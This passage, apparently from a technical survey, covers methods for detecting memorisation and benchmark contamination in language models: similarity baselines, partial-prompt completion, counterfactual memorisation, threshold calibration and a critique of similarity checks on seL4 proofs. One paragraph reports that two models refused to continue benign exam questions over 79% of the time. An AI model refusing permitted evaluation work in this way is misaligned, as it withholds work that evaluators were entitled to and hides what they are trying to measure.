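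Comparing only passing outputs can even reverse the order of two models, because weaker models pass mostly short tasks. Take a benchmark with 100 short and 100 long tasks:

| | Short tasks passed | Mean similarity, short | Long tasks passed | Mean similarity, long | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 0.85 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

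The stronger model's outputs are more similar to the reference solutions on both short and long tasks, but its overall mean similarity is lower because a larger share of its passing outputs come from long tasks. An evaluator who saw only the overall means in the last column would suspect the weaker model of memorisation instead of the stronger one.

### Similarity that falls with length

Long outputs usually resemble their references less than short ones do, but this does not rule out memorisation. A model that has memorised a long solution can still diverge from it partway through. In a proof, one different tactic can leave different subgoals, so that the next memorised line no longer applies.

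Suppose that a model reciting a memorised text has a 2% chance at each token of leaving it for good, and matches nothing afterwards. It is still on the text at token *k* with probability 0.98 to the power *k*, so the expected share of a text of *n* tokens that it reproduces is:

```
(0.98 + 0.98² + ... + 0.98ⁿ) / n
```

This gives an overlap of 0.90 for 10 tokens, 0.74 for 30, 0.425 for 100 and 0.16 for 300. The curve falls steeply even though the model recites a memorised text every time. If the model had a 10% chance of rejoining the text at each token after a departure, the curve would be much flatter, and the overlap would settle at about 0.83 however long the text was. Recall can therefore produce either a steep fall in overlap or almost no fall.

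Language models also reproduce real training text less often when the match must be longer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages and the next 50 tokens for 0.74%. Some of the short matches were luck. The test's false-positive rate, based on comparable passages written after the training data ended, was 1.84% at 10 tokens and 0.04% at 50. Subtracting these rates still leaves a fall from 5.7 to 0.7 percentage points.

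The same figures do not fit a single departure rate. If the model had the same chance of continuing correctly at every token of every passage, a success rate of 7.54% over 10 tokens would imply about two successes in a million over 50 tokens. The observed rate was thousands of times higher, so a small group of passages must be much easier for the model to reproduce than the rest. An average curve can hide such a group. If a model had completely memorised ten long solutions in a benchmark of several hundred, mean similarity would still fall with length.

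The position of the matches is more informative than the slope of the curve. If a model reciting a long text has a 2% chance of departing from it at each token, it reproduces about 49 tokens on average before departing. In a text of 160 tokens, this gives an overlap of about 0.3, all in one run at the start. An independent solver could reach the same overlap through short matches scattered across the text. Reporting the longest shared run alongside the similarity score would distinguish the two cases.

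### Partial-prompt completion

Evaluators can also look for memorisation with *partial-prompt completion*, in which they show a model the first part of a benchmark item and compare its continuation with the true remainder. This avoids one weakness of comparing finished solutions, because the opening words prompt the model for one particular text instead of any correct answer. But if the remainder is very short, the model can still match it by chance.

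Anand (2026) measured the size of this problem in *How Much Is Left Matters*, using seven small open models from four families and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Anand cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and had the model continue it with greedy decoding. Anand flagged a problem if the continuation scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L against the true remainder, and also recorded exact matches, in which the continuation began with the whole remainder.

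Anand measured how often the test gives false alarms by running it on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models, but three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, so Anand also reported the 2026 results separately.

The rate of flags on MATH-500 fell steeply as the remainder grew. These are the results for the larger model in each family, with 60% of each problem shown:

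| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the model, remainders of eight words or fewer produced between 49% and 73% of all flags. The flag rate falls as remainders get longer, even for Qwen2.5, the family most strongly suspected in earlier work of memorising MATH-500, so a falling rate does not rule out memorisation.

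The AIME problems show how many flags can be false. With 60% of the problem shown, ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of cases across all models and 6.7% for the model with the highest rate, while exact match flagged none. With 80% shown, ROUGE-L flagged 13.1% and exact match 8.6%. On the 2026 problems, exact match still flagged 6.2%, and every model had at least one false alarm. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and with 80% shown, that request may be all the model has left to complete.

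Stock phrases explain only part of this. Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that correcting for wording shared across problems would remove at least 30% of the MATH-500 flags, but it removed only 21%. Most of the short matches were specific to the problem, for example because the last words restated a quantity already defined in the opening. The same happens in proofs, where an earlier step may leave only one sensible way to finish. Removing common words such as `apply` and `done` will not eliminate these matches.

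Testing on a longer remainder reduces false positives but increases false negatives, because a model reciting from memory has more text to reproduce without error and a shorter opening to prompt its recall. Qwen2.5-7B completed 25.4% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when shown the first 80% of each problem, 8.8% when shown 60% and 3.6% when shown 40%. Some of the lost matches were probably chance, but others may have been real recall that the harder test missed.

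Later training can hide memorisation at any length. The two R1-Distill models are built on Qwen2.5-Math models. Anand cites Wu and colleagues' finding that one of these base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. The distilled version completed only 2.6%. It may still benefit from the memorised problems even though it has lost the ability to recite them, but Anand does not regard this as proven.

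Olmo 3's results are another reason for caution, because its flags did not track whether a problem appeared in public training data. The model was flagged on 1 of 28 problems found in a large collection of web text, and on 16 of 163 found neither there nor in its predecessor's training data. Anand could not search Olmo 3's own training data, so these collections are only a substitute, but the pattern suggests that most of its flags came from predictable endings.

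### Setting a minimum length

The simplest remedy is to leave short texts out. Anand suggests requiring at least 15 words in the remainder. This would remove the most unreliable cases, but when 60% of each problem is shown, it would exclude 340 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The result would apply only to the other 160, and a model might well have memorised short problems more often than long ones.

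In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) used a minimum of this kind for a benchmark of Korean examination questions with images. They showed models the first 35% of each question and tested only questions of more than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often begin with generic instructions that do not identify the question. The rule also guarantees a remainder of almost 100 tokens, long enough to make a chance match improbable.

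Using long questions did not solve the test's other problems. Another model rated each continuation from 0 to 100 for how exactly it reproduced the original. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Pro scored close to zero, but they refused to continue at least 79% of the time on every group of questions, and usually more than 90%. Refusals provide no evidence about what a model has memorised. Gemini 3 Flash attempted more of the questions and averaged between 7 and 19, which is better evidence against verbatim recall, though only for the long questions.

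A minimum length can work for code if the evaluator combines it with other conditions. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, wanted a rule for deciding when generated code is too similar to an existing function to be an independent creation. They asked the code model WizardCoder to complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had not seen. Some completions of unseen functions matched the original perfectly, so high similarity was not enough. Xu and colleagues settled on four conditions:

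- the original function body has more than 10 lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3;
- the highest of three text similarity scores is above 0.6;
- the output and the original share at least one identical comment.

No completion of an unseen function met all four. Xu and colleagues then tested the rule on another 10,000 unseen functions, again with no false positives, so the rule's false-positive rate for WizardCoder is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The rule flagged only 24 of the first 10,000 functions from the training data and 31 of the second 10,000. Nobody knows how many of those functions WizardCoder had memorised, so the share that the rule missed is unknown, but the rule excludes every short function and every memorised function without comments. It is suitable for proving that particular outputs were copied, but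 not for showing that a model copied little.

### Reporting length bins separately

An evaluator can keep short texts by dividing the tasks into groups by length and reporting each group's scores. It is best to group tasks by the length of the reference, which is the same for every model, and to set the boundaries before looking at the results. To compare models with a single number, the evaluator can average the group scores using fixed weights. Weighting short and long tasks equally in the earlier example gives the weaker model 0.55 and the stronger one 0.625, which restores the correct order.

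Smaller groups make the results less certain. In Anand's longest bin, the 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B represents three problems out of 55. The other models in the table had none, but zero out of 55 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so the apparent difference could easily be due to chance. Wider bins contain more tasks but mix texts of more varied length, which brings back part of the original problem.

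Length bins also treat all texts of the same length alike. A ten-token proof that cites an obscure lemma is much more distinctive than one that applies `simp` and `auto`, but both fall in the same bin.

### Weighting by predictability

A more precise remedy is to give each match less weight the easier the text was to predict. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, developed a way to do this for models that reveal the probability of each token. They multiply the token probabilities to obtain the probability of a whole ending, and then compare two cases:

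```
ratio = P(ending after its own beginning)
        / average P(ending after random beginnings)
```

Tiwari and colleagues give the example "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may give the name a high probability because it is a common placeholder, but it would also give the name a fairly high probability after many other beginnings, so the ratio of the first probability to the second stays low. They count an ending as memorised only if both its probability after its own beginning and this ratio exceed set thresholds.

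Tiwari and colleagues applied the measure to the Llama and OPT language models, estimating the average from 5,000 randomly chosen passages of training data. For the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the endings that a simple probability threshold classed as memorised failed the new test. The failure rate was highest for names of four tokens. In a small experiment, they retrained a model 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and found that the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71.

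The measure requires token probabilities, which most closed models do not provide. It also requires random beginnings that resemble the training data, and the evaluator has to set a new threshold for every model. Tiwari and colleagues have not tested it on models further trained as assistants, which are the models people usually evaluate.

Proofs are also a problem because the ratio corrects for endings that are common everywhere but not for endings that the beginning makes obvious. For example, the step `rewrite IHk` is almost routine after `induction k` and `simpl` but extremely improbable after a random passage of text, so the ratio would be high and the step would look memorised. Drawing the random beginnings from other Rocq proofs would help a little, but most of them would still not lead to that step. The problem-specific matches that Anand found would probably also have high ratios.

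Token probabilities can also reveal memorisation in long texts that a single output would miss. If a model gives each of 50 memorised tokens a probability of 0.8, it will produce the whole passage only about once in 70,000 attempts, but that may still be far more likely than a passage it had never seen. When Cooper and colleagues used probabilities instead of exact copies and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they detected memorisation in 2.64% of 50-token endings and 1.06% of 10-token endings, after subtracting false positives. The longer endings provided more evidence, although the model reproduced far fewer of them exactly.

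For closed models, the evaluator can estimate predictability by giving the same task to models from other developers. If 30 of 50 outputs contain the same one-line proof as the reference, an independent solver would choose it with probability of about 0.6, and a match favours memorisation by only 0.95/0.6, or 1.6 to 1. If one of the 50 contains it, the ratio is nearly 50 to 1, though a single occurrence gives only a rough estimate.

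Anand used a version of this comparison, keeping a flag only if the median score of the models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5. With 60% of each problem shown, this reduced the flags for Qwen2.5-7B from 22.6% to 11.4% of problems and left flags on at most 1.6% of problems for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen2.5-7B's corrected rate stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% at all three cutting points, while its uncorrected rate rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. The comparison fails if the other models have memorised the same public solution, because their matching outputs then make a recited proof look like an obvious one.

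## Choosing a baseline and a threshold

Anand's comparison with other models is one way to estimate the *baseline similarity*, which is how similar an output would be to the reference if the model had not memorised it. A raw score can't be interpreted without such an estimate. Suppose a model's proof has an edit similarity of 0.6 to the reference. This is no evidence of memorisation if proofs by people and models that have never seen the reference also tend to score about 0.6 on that theorem, but it is fairly strong evidence if they tend to score 0.2.

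To demonstrate the problem with a deliberately extreme case, Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. The model did this equally often for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not, because it could copy them from the prompt. An evaluator who tried only the training passages could have mistaken copying for memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found the same flaw in a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded on a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

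If the baseline is too low, ordinary resemblance looks like memorisation, and if it is too high, real memorisation goes unnoticed.

### Independent human solutions to the same task

An obvious baseline is the similarity between two people's independently written solutions to the same task. If the task forces certain names or steps, the two human solutions will share them too. Most benchmarks publish only one solution per task, so the evaluator has to commission more or use tasks with many public solutions, such as competitions on the data-science site Kaggle.

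This baseline may be too low because people's habits probably vary more than a model's. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, in *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, expect models to write code near the middle of the styles in their training data, whereas individual programmers depart from it. In the earlier example of a proof with three possible forms, two people agree on the form with probability 0.38, but a model that always writes the most popular form agrees with a human reference with probability 0.5. Over five independent choices, a model that has memorised nothing is about four times as likely as a second person to match the reference (0.031 compared with 0.008).

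The baseline can also be too high. Once a solution is public, later authors may have read it, so solutions that look independent may contain copied text.

### Solutions to different tasks

Comparing solutions to different tasks is much easier, since every benchmark contains plenty of them. This shows how much similarity comes from the language, common boilerplate and the style of the collection. But it misses the similarity that the task itself requires, so the baseline is too low.

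In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error. They had coding agents produce 54 from-scratch rewrites of six open-source Python projects, with the original code in the workspace. On average, a rewrite used 54% of the original's external libraries. The five unrelated projects used only 10% of them, which makes the rewrites look heavily derived from the originals.

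One of the researchers then wrote a new version of each project from a description of what it should do, without copying from the original. These versions also used 54% of the original's libraries. They shared 50% of its distinctive details, such as unusual strings and settings, compared with 45% for the rewrites. A face-swapping program needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it, so most of the apparent inheritance came from the task. The exact percentages are uncertain because there was only one version per project and the researcher extended all six after seeing the first results, but the gap between 10% and 54% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

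A similarity score at the level of unrelated code rules out extensive verbatim copying but not the use of the original. Moumoula and colleagues also used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that looks for shared runs of syntax, to compare the programs. Rewrites of different projects, which serve as the unrelated baseline, had a median similarity of 3.0% and a maximum of 10.5%. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 scored no higher than 10.5% against their own originals, even though the agents had access to those originals.

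Anand's MATH-500 results show the same weakness. Comparing each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length still left 19.6% of problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.0% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison with other models on the same problem, described earlier, removed many more flags.

### Tasks published after training ended

A model cannot have memorised a solution written after its training ended. The similarity between its outputs and the reference solutions for new tasks is therefore a baseline that reflects the model's own abilities and habits. It is difficult to find new tasks that resemble the old ones in every other way.

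Rahman and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained classifiers to distinguish human-written Python from code by four language models. They tested the classifiers on 846 functions and 555 classes from repositories created after 2024, later than the training data of all four models. Performance fell by an average of 26.3 percentage points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models might have memorised some of the older human code, which could have made the original results misleading. But the way models write code may also have changed, and the newer functions may have differed in length or complexity. Rahman and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

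If the new tasks used as a baseline are longer or more unusual than the benchmark's tasks, their similarity scores will be lower, and an uncontaminated benchmark will look contaminated. Matching the two sets of tasks by length, source and type reduces this error.

New tasks can also contain old material. Anand notes that similar versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME competition were online before the contest. When Cooper and colleagues used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as unseen text, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Undetected old material raises the baseline and hides memorisation, but does not create false evidence of it.

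### A model trained without the item

The ideal baseline would come from a second model that is identical except that its training data did not include the reference solution. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text *x* as:

```
mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]
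```

Here *S* is a random part of a training collection, *A(S)* is the model trained on it, and *M* measures how well that model reproduces *x*. *E* is an average over different choices of *S* and over the randomness of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true tokens before them as *M*, but a similarity score would also work.

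Suppose models trained with the lemma about adding zero reproduce its published proof with an average similarity of 0.95, and models trained without it average 0.90. The proof's counterfactual memorisation is only 0.05, because almost any model would write it. If the averages for an obscure 40-line proof are 0.70 and 0.20, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.50, even though the raw similarity is lower.

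Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a collection, so each text was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. They used the same 400 models to produce an estimate for every text, since training a separate model for each one would have taken far too much compute. They did this for three collections.

An unusual news item in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about stock options that a website had produced from a template scored 0.036, because many nearly identical articles remained in the training data when it was left out. Benchmark solutions also often have many public copies. If a hundred websites host a reference proof and the evaluator removes only one copy, the second model will memorise the proof too and the difference will be close to zero. The comparison works only if every copy, including lightly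 edited ones, is missing from the second model's training data.

Training hundreds of models is infeasible for a large commercial system. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) used an approximation that needs less computation. They studied whether a code-completion model would memorise examples from each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train one model to predict people's ratings and then use its scores to train another.

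Many code completions are easy to guess, so a model can get them right without having memorised them. For example, the natural continuation of `range(10` is a closing bracket. Pappu and colleagues therefore removed examples whose target was shorter than 10 tokens. They also removed examples where the prompt and target were so similar that the model could copy one from the other, which they defined as an edit distance below half the length of the longer one.

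For the remaining examples, the control was a single model that had not trained on any of them. An example counted as memorised only if the edit distance between the tested model's completion and the target was at most 10% of the length of the longer text, and the control model's completion did not meet this threshold. When a completion was longer than the target, the distance was the smallest one found by sliding a window of the target's length along the completion.

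By this measure, a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model trained directly on the examples memorised 17.6% of them. When only the model that predicts ratings was trained on the examples, the final model memorised 0.9%. Easy targets cannot explain this large difference, because both figures come from the same examples and the same control. The 17.6% itself is less certain than the difference. The control model was not trained on any of the examples, so the directly trained model may have matched some targets because it had learned the set's general style.

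### An older model

Evaluators who cannot train a control model can sometimes use an earlier version of the model they are testing. If that version was not trained on the benchmark, its outputs show how much similarity arises without that exposure. The main problem is that later versions are usually better at programming, so they may solve more tasks and write more solutions that resemble the reference without having memorised any. An older model therefore tends to give a baseline that is too low. However, if it had already seen copies of the solutions, the baseline will be too high.

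Meeus and colleagues used earlier versions of models to look for *functional memorisation*, in which a model reproduces what a function in its training data does but not its wording. Their main experiment used OLMo 3, a model family whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The reference model was saved before a late stage of training, and the target model after it. They also tested two other pairs, based on StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

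They selected functions of 10 to 50 lines from the late-stage training data, in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. A language model chose those with meaningful logic, such as business rules, until there were 5,000 per dataset, or fewer for Rust and Go. Each model had to complete a function from its first line and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, without the description of what the function should do.

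Meeus and colleagues measured textual similarity with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts shared runs of one to four tokens, and called a completion near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75. To compare behaviour, they had a coding agent supply 10 different inputs and build an environment in which both functions could run. Two runs matched only if everything observable was identical, including return values, errors, printed output and changes to files. The functions counted as equivalent if at least 80% of the runs matched.

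The agent's tests also had to include at least eight inputs that ran without error on the original function, reached 80% of its lines and produced at least two different results. About 90% of the functions passed these checks. The tests took two minutes per function in Python and five in Rust.

On 5,000 Python functions from the CraneCode dataset, the larger OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, produced near-verbatim completions 1.6% of the time. The reference model did so 1.2% of the time, so the 1.6% can't be taken as the memorisation rate. CraneCode was rewritten from public Python code, so the reference model may have seen similar functions, or the functions may have been easy to predict.

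Only 0.5% of the functions were near-verbatim for the target model but not for the reference model. This exceeds the difference between their overall match rates, 1.6% and 1.2%, because the reference also matched some functions that the target did not. In round numbers, the target matched 80 functions and the reference matched 60, with 55 in common, so the target alone matched 25 and the reference alone matched 5. The extra training data cannot explain those 5, which suggests that a few of the 25 are also random variation. The net excess of 20 functions, or 0.4%, is the safer estimate, and improved programming ability may account for part of it.

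A completion counted as functionally memorised if it behaved like the original, its BLEU score was below 0.75 and the reference model's completion did not behave like the original. The rate was 1.0–3.4% for the larger OLMo 3 model, depending on the dataset, 0.7–2.8% for the smaller one and 0.3–0.5% for the other two pairs. In one example, the target model reproduced a function's hard-coded values for particular cities in completely restructured code. Its completion had a BLEU score of 0.26 but behaved like the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's completion did so on none.

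Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that behaved like the originals. Running the code missed 66.9% of the near-verbatim completions, because they did not behave like the originals. Some shared only boilerplate or parts of the function with the originals. A low text score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a solution from its training data, and a high score does not show that the model reproduced a working solution.

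Some functional matches may not reflect memorisation of one particular text. In the Python data for the larger model, functions that matched in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 examples with similar meaning elsewhere in the late-stage training data, compared with 14 for functions that did not match. The model may have learned logic common to all of those examples. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that the late stage included much other data that could have improved the target model's programming ability. The city example is harder to explain this way, because general programming skill would not enable the model to reproduce arbitrary values.

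### When there is one obvious way to write a function

Rahman and colleagues decided against using similarity to test whether their models had memorised the human-written functions. Many of the functions, such as those that return a stored value or wrap a standard sorting routine, had only a few sensible implementations, so a close match would not show that a model had memorised them.

They also argued that comparing functions with whole classes would not help, because higher similarity on functions could equally mean that models had memorised more of them or that functions are shorter and simpler. They did not know what the models had trained on, so they thought any number they reported would suggest a conclusion the data could not support.

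This is a sound objection to raw similarity scores, but it does not rule out comparing them with scores for equally obvious functions that the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues propose this kind of comparison. They match the texts under test with unseen texts of similar length, from the same kind of source and in the same format, and apply the same procedure to both. If many unseen texts score highly because they are predictable, the threshold rises. In the word-for-word repetition test, for example, unseen passages score as highly as training passages, so the method does not classify the training passages as memorised.

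The threshold can vary greatly with the length of the text. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues scored each ending by the probability the model assigned it. At strict false-positive rates, a 10-token ending needed a probability of about 0.95 to count as memorised, but a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. A single threshold for both lengths would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

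Matching only partly answers the objection, because the false-positive rate is an average over all the unseen texts. Suppose 20% of the unseen functions return a stored value, and a quarter of those exceed the threshold by coincidence, while none of the others do. The overall false-positive rate is 5%, but the rate for the simple functions is 25%. If simple functions make up 60% of the benchmark, its false-positive rate will be 15%, three times the intended figure. The evaluator therefore needs to match the tasks by how predictable their solutions are, as well as by source and length. Even then, a high score on one very simple function is weak evidence of how the model produced the code.

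### Setting a threshold from the baseline

Evaluators often take their threshold from earlier work. A threshold of 0.75 is common for BLEU and has also been used with DiffBLEU, a measure for patches. But *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* points out that measures of memorisation have many parameters, and that arbitrary choices among them can greatly change the reported rate. The paper proposes estimating how often each measure gives false positives.

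Cooper and colleagues' method sets the threshold from the scores of *N* unseen tasks, called *controls*. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α, without looking at the scores. The rest is simple counting:

```
K         = α × (N + 1), rounded down
threshold = the K-th highest control score
p(s)      = (1 + number of control scores ≥ s) / (N + 1)
```

If the model has not memorised a benchmark solution and the controls are well matched, the solution's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the *N* + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top *K* is therefore *K*/(*N* + 1). *p(s)* is the smallest false-positive rate at which a solution with score *s* would count as memorised.

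Suppose there are 99 controls, and the five highest edit similarities are 0.91, 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.74. For a false-positive rate of 5%, *K* is 5 and the threshold is 0.74, so the evaluator flags every output that scores above 0.74. An output that scores 0.86 has a *p* of 2/100, or 0.02, because one control scores at least that high. The smallest possible *p* is 1/100, so a false-positive rate below 1% would require more controls.

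Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, and the model's outputs exceed 0.74 on 26 of them. With no memorisation, about 5% of the 200 outputs, or 10, would exceed it. The excess is 16 outputs, or 8 percentage points. The table shows how the excess changes with stricter thresholds.

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Outputs above it | Expected without memorisation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 26 | 10 | 16 |
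| 2% | 0.84 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

A stricter threshold finds less of the memorisation, but a larger share of the outputs it flags are likely to be real cases. About 62% of the flags are excess at a threshold of 0.74, compared with 78% at 0.91. The calculation does not show which flags are the excess ones.

The excess is also uncertain because both samples are small. With 99 controls, the true false-positive rate at 0.74 could easily be between 2% and 10%. If we also allow for chance variation in the 200 benchmark results, the excess is roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. More controls or more benchmark tasks would narrow this range.

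On average, the excess underestimates the share of memorised solutions, because some memorised solutions score below the threshold. If the model reproduces every memorised solution closely enough to be flagged, an 8-point excess means it memorised about 8.4% of the reference solutions. If it does so only half the time, the share is about 18%. An excess near zero could mean that the model memorised nothing, or that it rarely reproduces what it memorised.

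Even with a low false-positive rate, many flags can be wrong if true matches are rare. Meeus and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge functional equivalence without running the code. The best judge found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only 1.97% of the functions were equivalent, so in a set of 5,000 the judge would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag about 49, which means more than two in five flags would be wrong.

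Outputs can also vary between runs. Moumoula and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of project and agent three times with the same instructions, and in 7 of them the JPlag scores fell on both sides of 25%. Taking the median of several runs makes the result more stable, provided the evaluator does the same for the controls.

A single large program or document has no set of similar items for calculating a false-positive rate. For this case, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They scored every 50-token passage, removed old quotations from the later book, and set the threshold at its highest remaining score. By this test, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. The same approach could work for a large reference repository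 if the evaluator can find a new project of the same kind, ideally by the same developers.

### Why human labels do not identify the cause

Another way to set a threshold is to show people pairs of programs, ask which pairs are "substantially similar", and choose the cutoff score that best reproduces their answers. This helps check that the measure agrees with human judgement, for example that renaming a variable does not change the score much. But the labellers see only the two programs, so they cannot tell whether the model recalled the reference solution or would have written the same thing without having seen it.

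Suppose a threshold of 0.7 agrees perfectly with human labels of "substantially similar", but people also give that label to 40% of independently written pairs of simple functions. A model that has memorised nothing could then exceed 0.7 on about 40% of simple functions, and a test using that threshold would wrongly flag them as memorised.

Xu and colleagues explain that in copyright law, a claim of copying normally requires both substantial similarity and evidence that the alleged copier had access to the original. Without evidence of access, the similarity must be striking enough to rule out independent creation. For a benchmark solution, contamination corresponds to access. But a contaminated model may still write an obvious function in the obvious way, so access and similarity together do not show that it used the memorised text.

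In the American copyright case *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which Moumoula and colleagues discuss, the court set aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints before comparing the programs. A good baseline does much the same statistically, by discounting the similarity that the task would produce even without memorisation.

Shared mistakes are especially informative, and Xu and colleagues note that courts take them into account. Two people may well write the same correct sorting function, but they are unlikely to make the same spelling mistake in a comment or include the same unused variable. The evaluator can check how often such details appear in solutions by people and models that have not seen the reference. If they almost never appear, even one match can be stronger evidence of memorisation than a high similarity score for the whole program.

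## Judging similarity checks on formal proofs

Few evaluations of automatic provers include a similarity check, and those that do seldom give a baseline. Nikolaou (2026) writes in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* that research on language-model provers relies almost entirely on success rates and rarely measures whether a model merely recalled a proof.

### The seL4 study

He and colleagues ran one of these checks on seL4, whose Isabelle proofs have been public for years. Of the 29,125 theorems in their dataset, they used 26,081 for training and drew another 2,192 at random from the same material for validation and testing. Isabelle groups proof files into sessions, which are similar to software libraries, and the remaining 852 theorems came from three sessions that were not used in training.

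They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 181,887 examples, each pairing a proof state with the step a human took from it. The tree search described earlier assembled the models' single-step predictions into proofs, with Sledgehammer as a fallback. With Mistral-7B, the system proved 2,167 theorems, 77.6% of those still valid. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%.

The base models might have trained on the public proofs, so He and colleagues compared the generated proofs with the human ones. Edit similarity and Jaccard similarity were both low, and both fell as the proofs got longer. They argue that a model reciting memorised proofs would score highly at every length, so the decline suggests that their model was "synthesizing novel proof strategies rather than recalling memorized ones". They make an exception for one- and two-line proofs, which can be written in only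 a few ways, but report that only 16.7% of even these were identical to the reference.

### Why the similarity scores are weak evidence

A falling curve does not rule out recitation, as the section on short outputs explained. In this system, similarity would also tend to fall with length because the search returns the first complete proof it finds. If the memorised step is among the 128 candidates at a state but another branch finishes sooner, the memorised step never appears in the output. A longer proof gives the search more opportunities to diverge from the reference.

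The prompt contains only the current proof state, without the theorem's name or the earlier steps, which also makes it hard for the model to recite a whole script. The model cannot continue a remembered text from its opening words, so it has to connect each state with the right step separately.

Sledgehammer probably makes similarity fall more steeply with proof length. Without it, the fine-tuned Mistral model proved 59.8% of theorems. If this figure and the 77.6% cover the same theorems, almost a quarter of the accepted proofs needed Sledgehammer. The search fails more often on theorems with long proofs, so Sledgehammer probably wrote more of those, and its steps are unlikely to resemble a human engineer's.

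Most of the compared proofs were also very short. The human proofs of the solved theorems total 6,235 lines, an average of less than three lines per theorem. The system proved around 20% of the 393 theorems with human proofs of more than ten lines, so the curve is based on only about 80 proofs above that length. He and colleagues give the share of exact copies only for the shortest proofs, so a few long copies could go unnoticed in the averages.

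Comparing only solved theorems misses any case in which the model recited the beginning of a proof and then got stuck. But a system that could recite long proofs would solve the theorems they prove, so recited proofs should be overrepresented among the 80. The low average similarity across all 80 therefore makes it unlikely that the system solved most of them by reciting the human script.

Without a baseline, we can't tell whether 16.7% is high or low for one- and two-line proofs. Fine-tuning on 26,081 proofs from the same project teaches a model the project's style, which should make coincidental matches more common. *HybridProver* (2025), a paper on another Isabelle prover, also describes fine-tuning as teaching a model to generate proof patterns similar to its training data. Because He and colleagues split most of the theorems at random, a test theorem may also have a near-duplicate in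 the training set, and a model could adapt the near-duplicate's proof into an exact match without having seen the reference. The skeleton comparison in *Pythagoras-Prover* would show how many such near-duplicates there are.

One possible baseline is the similarity between different models' proofs of the same theorem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this comparison in a very simple logical system, where each step either cites an axiom or applies a single inference rule. For the problems that both models in a pair solved, it reports how often their proofs used the same steps the same number of times, and how often those steps were also in the same order. If unrelated models often wrote the same one-line seL4 proofs, a model's proof matching the human one would be weak evidence of memorisation. He and colleagues could also report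 the exact-match rate separately for the three sessions excluded from training, where the model had not learned from neighbouring proofs.

### Stronger evidence from the same study

Other results in the study support the conclusion better than the similarity scores do. With the same tree search and no Sledgehammer, Mistral-7B proved 0.0% of theorems before fine-tuning and 59.8% after, while Qwen3-1.7B proved 0.1% before and 57.1% after. If the base models had memorised the seL4 proofs and could reproduce them in this setting, they would have proved many more theorems.

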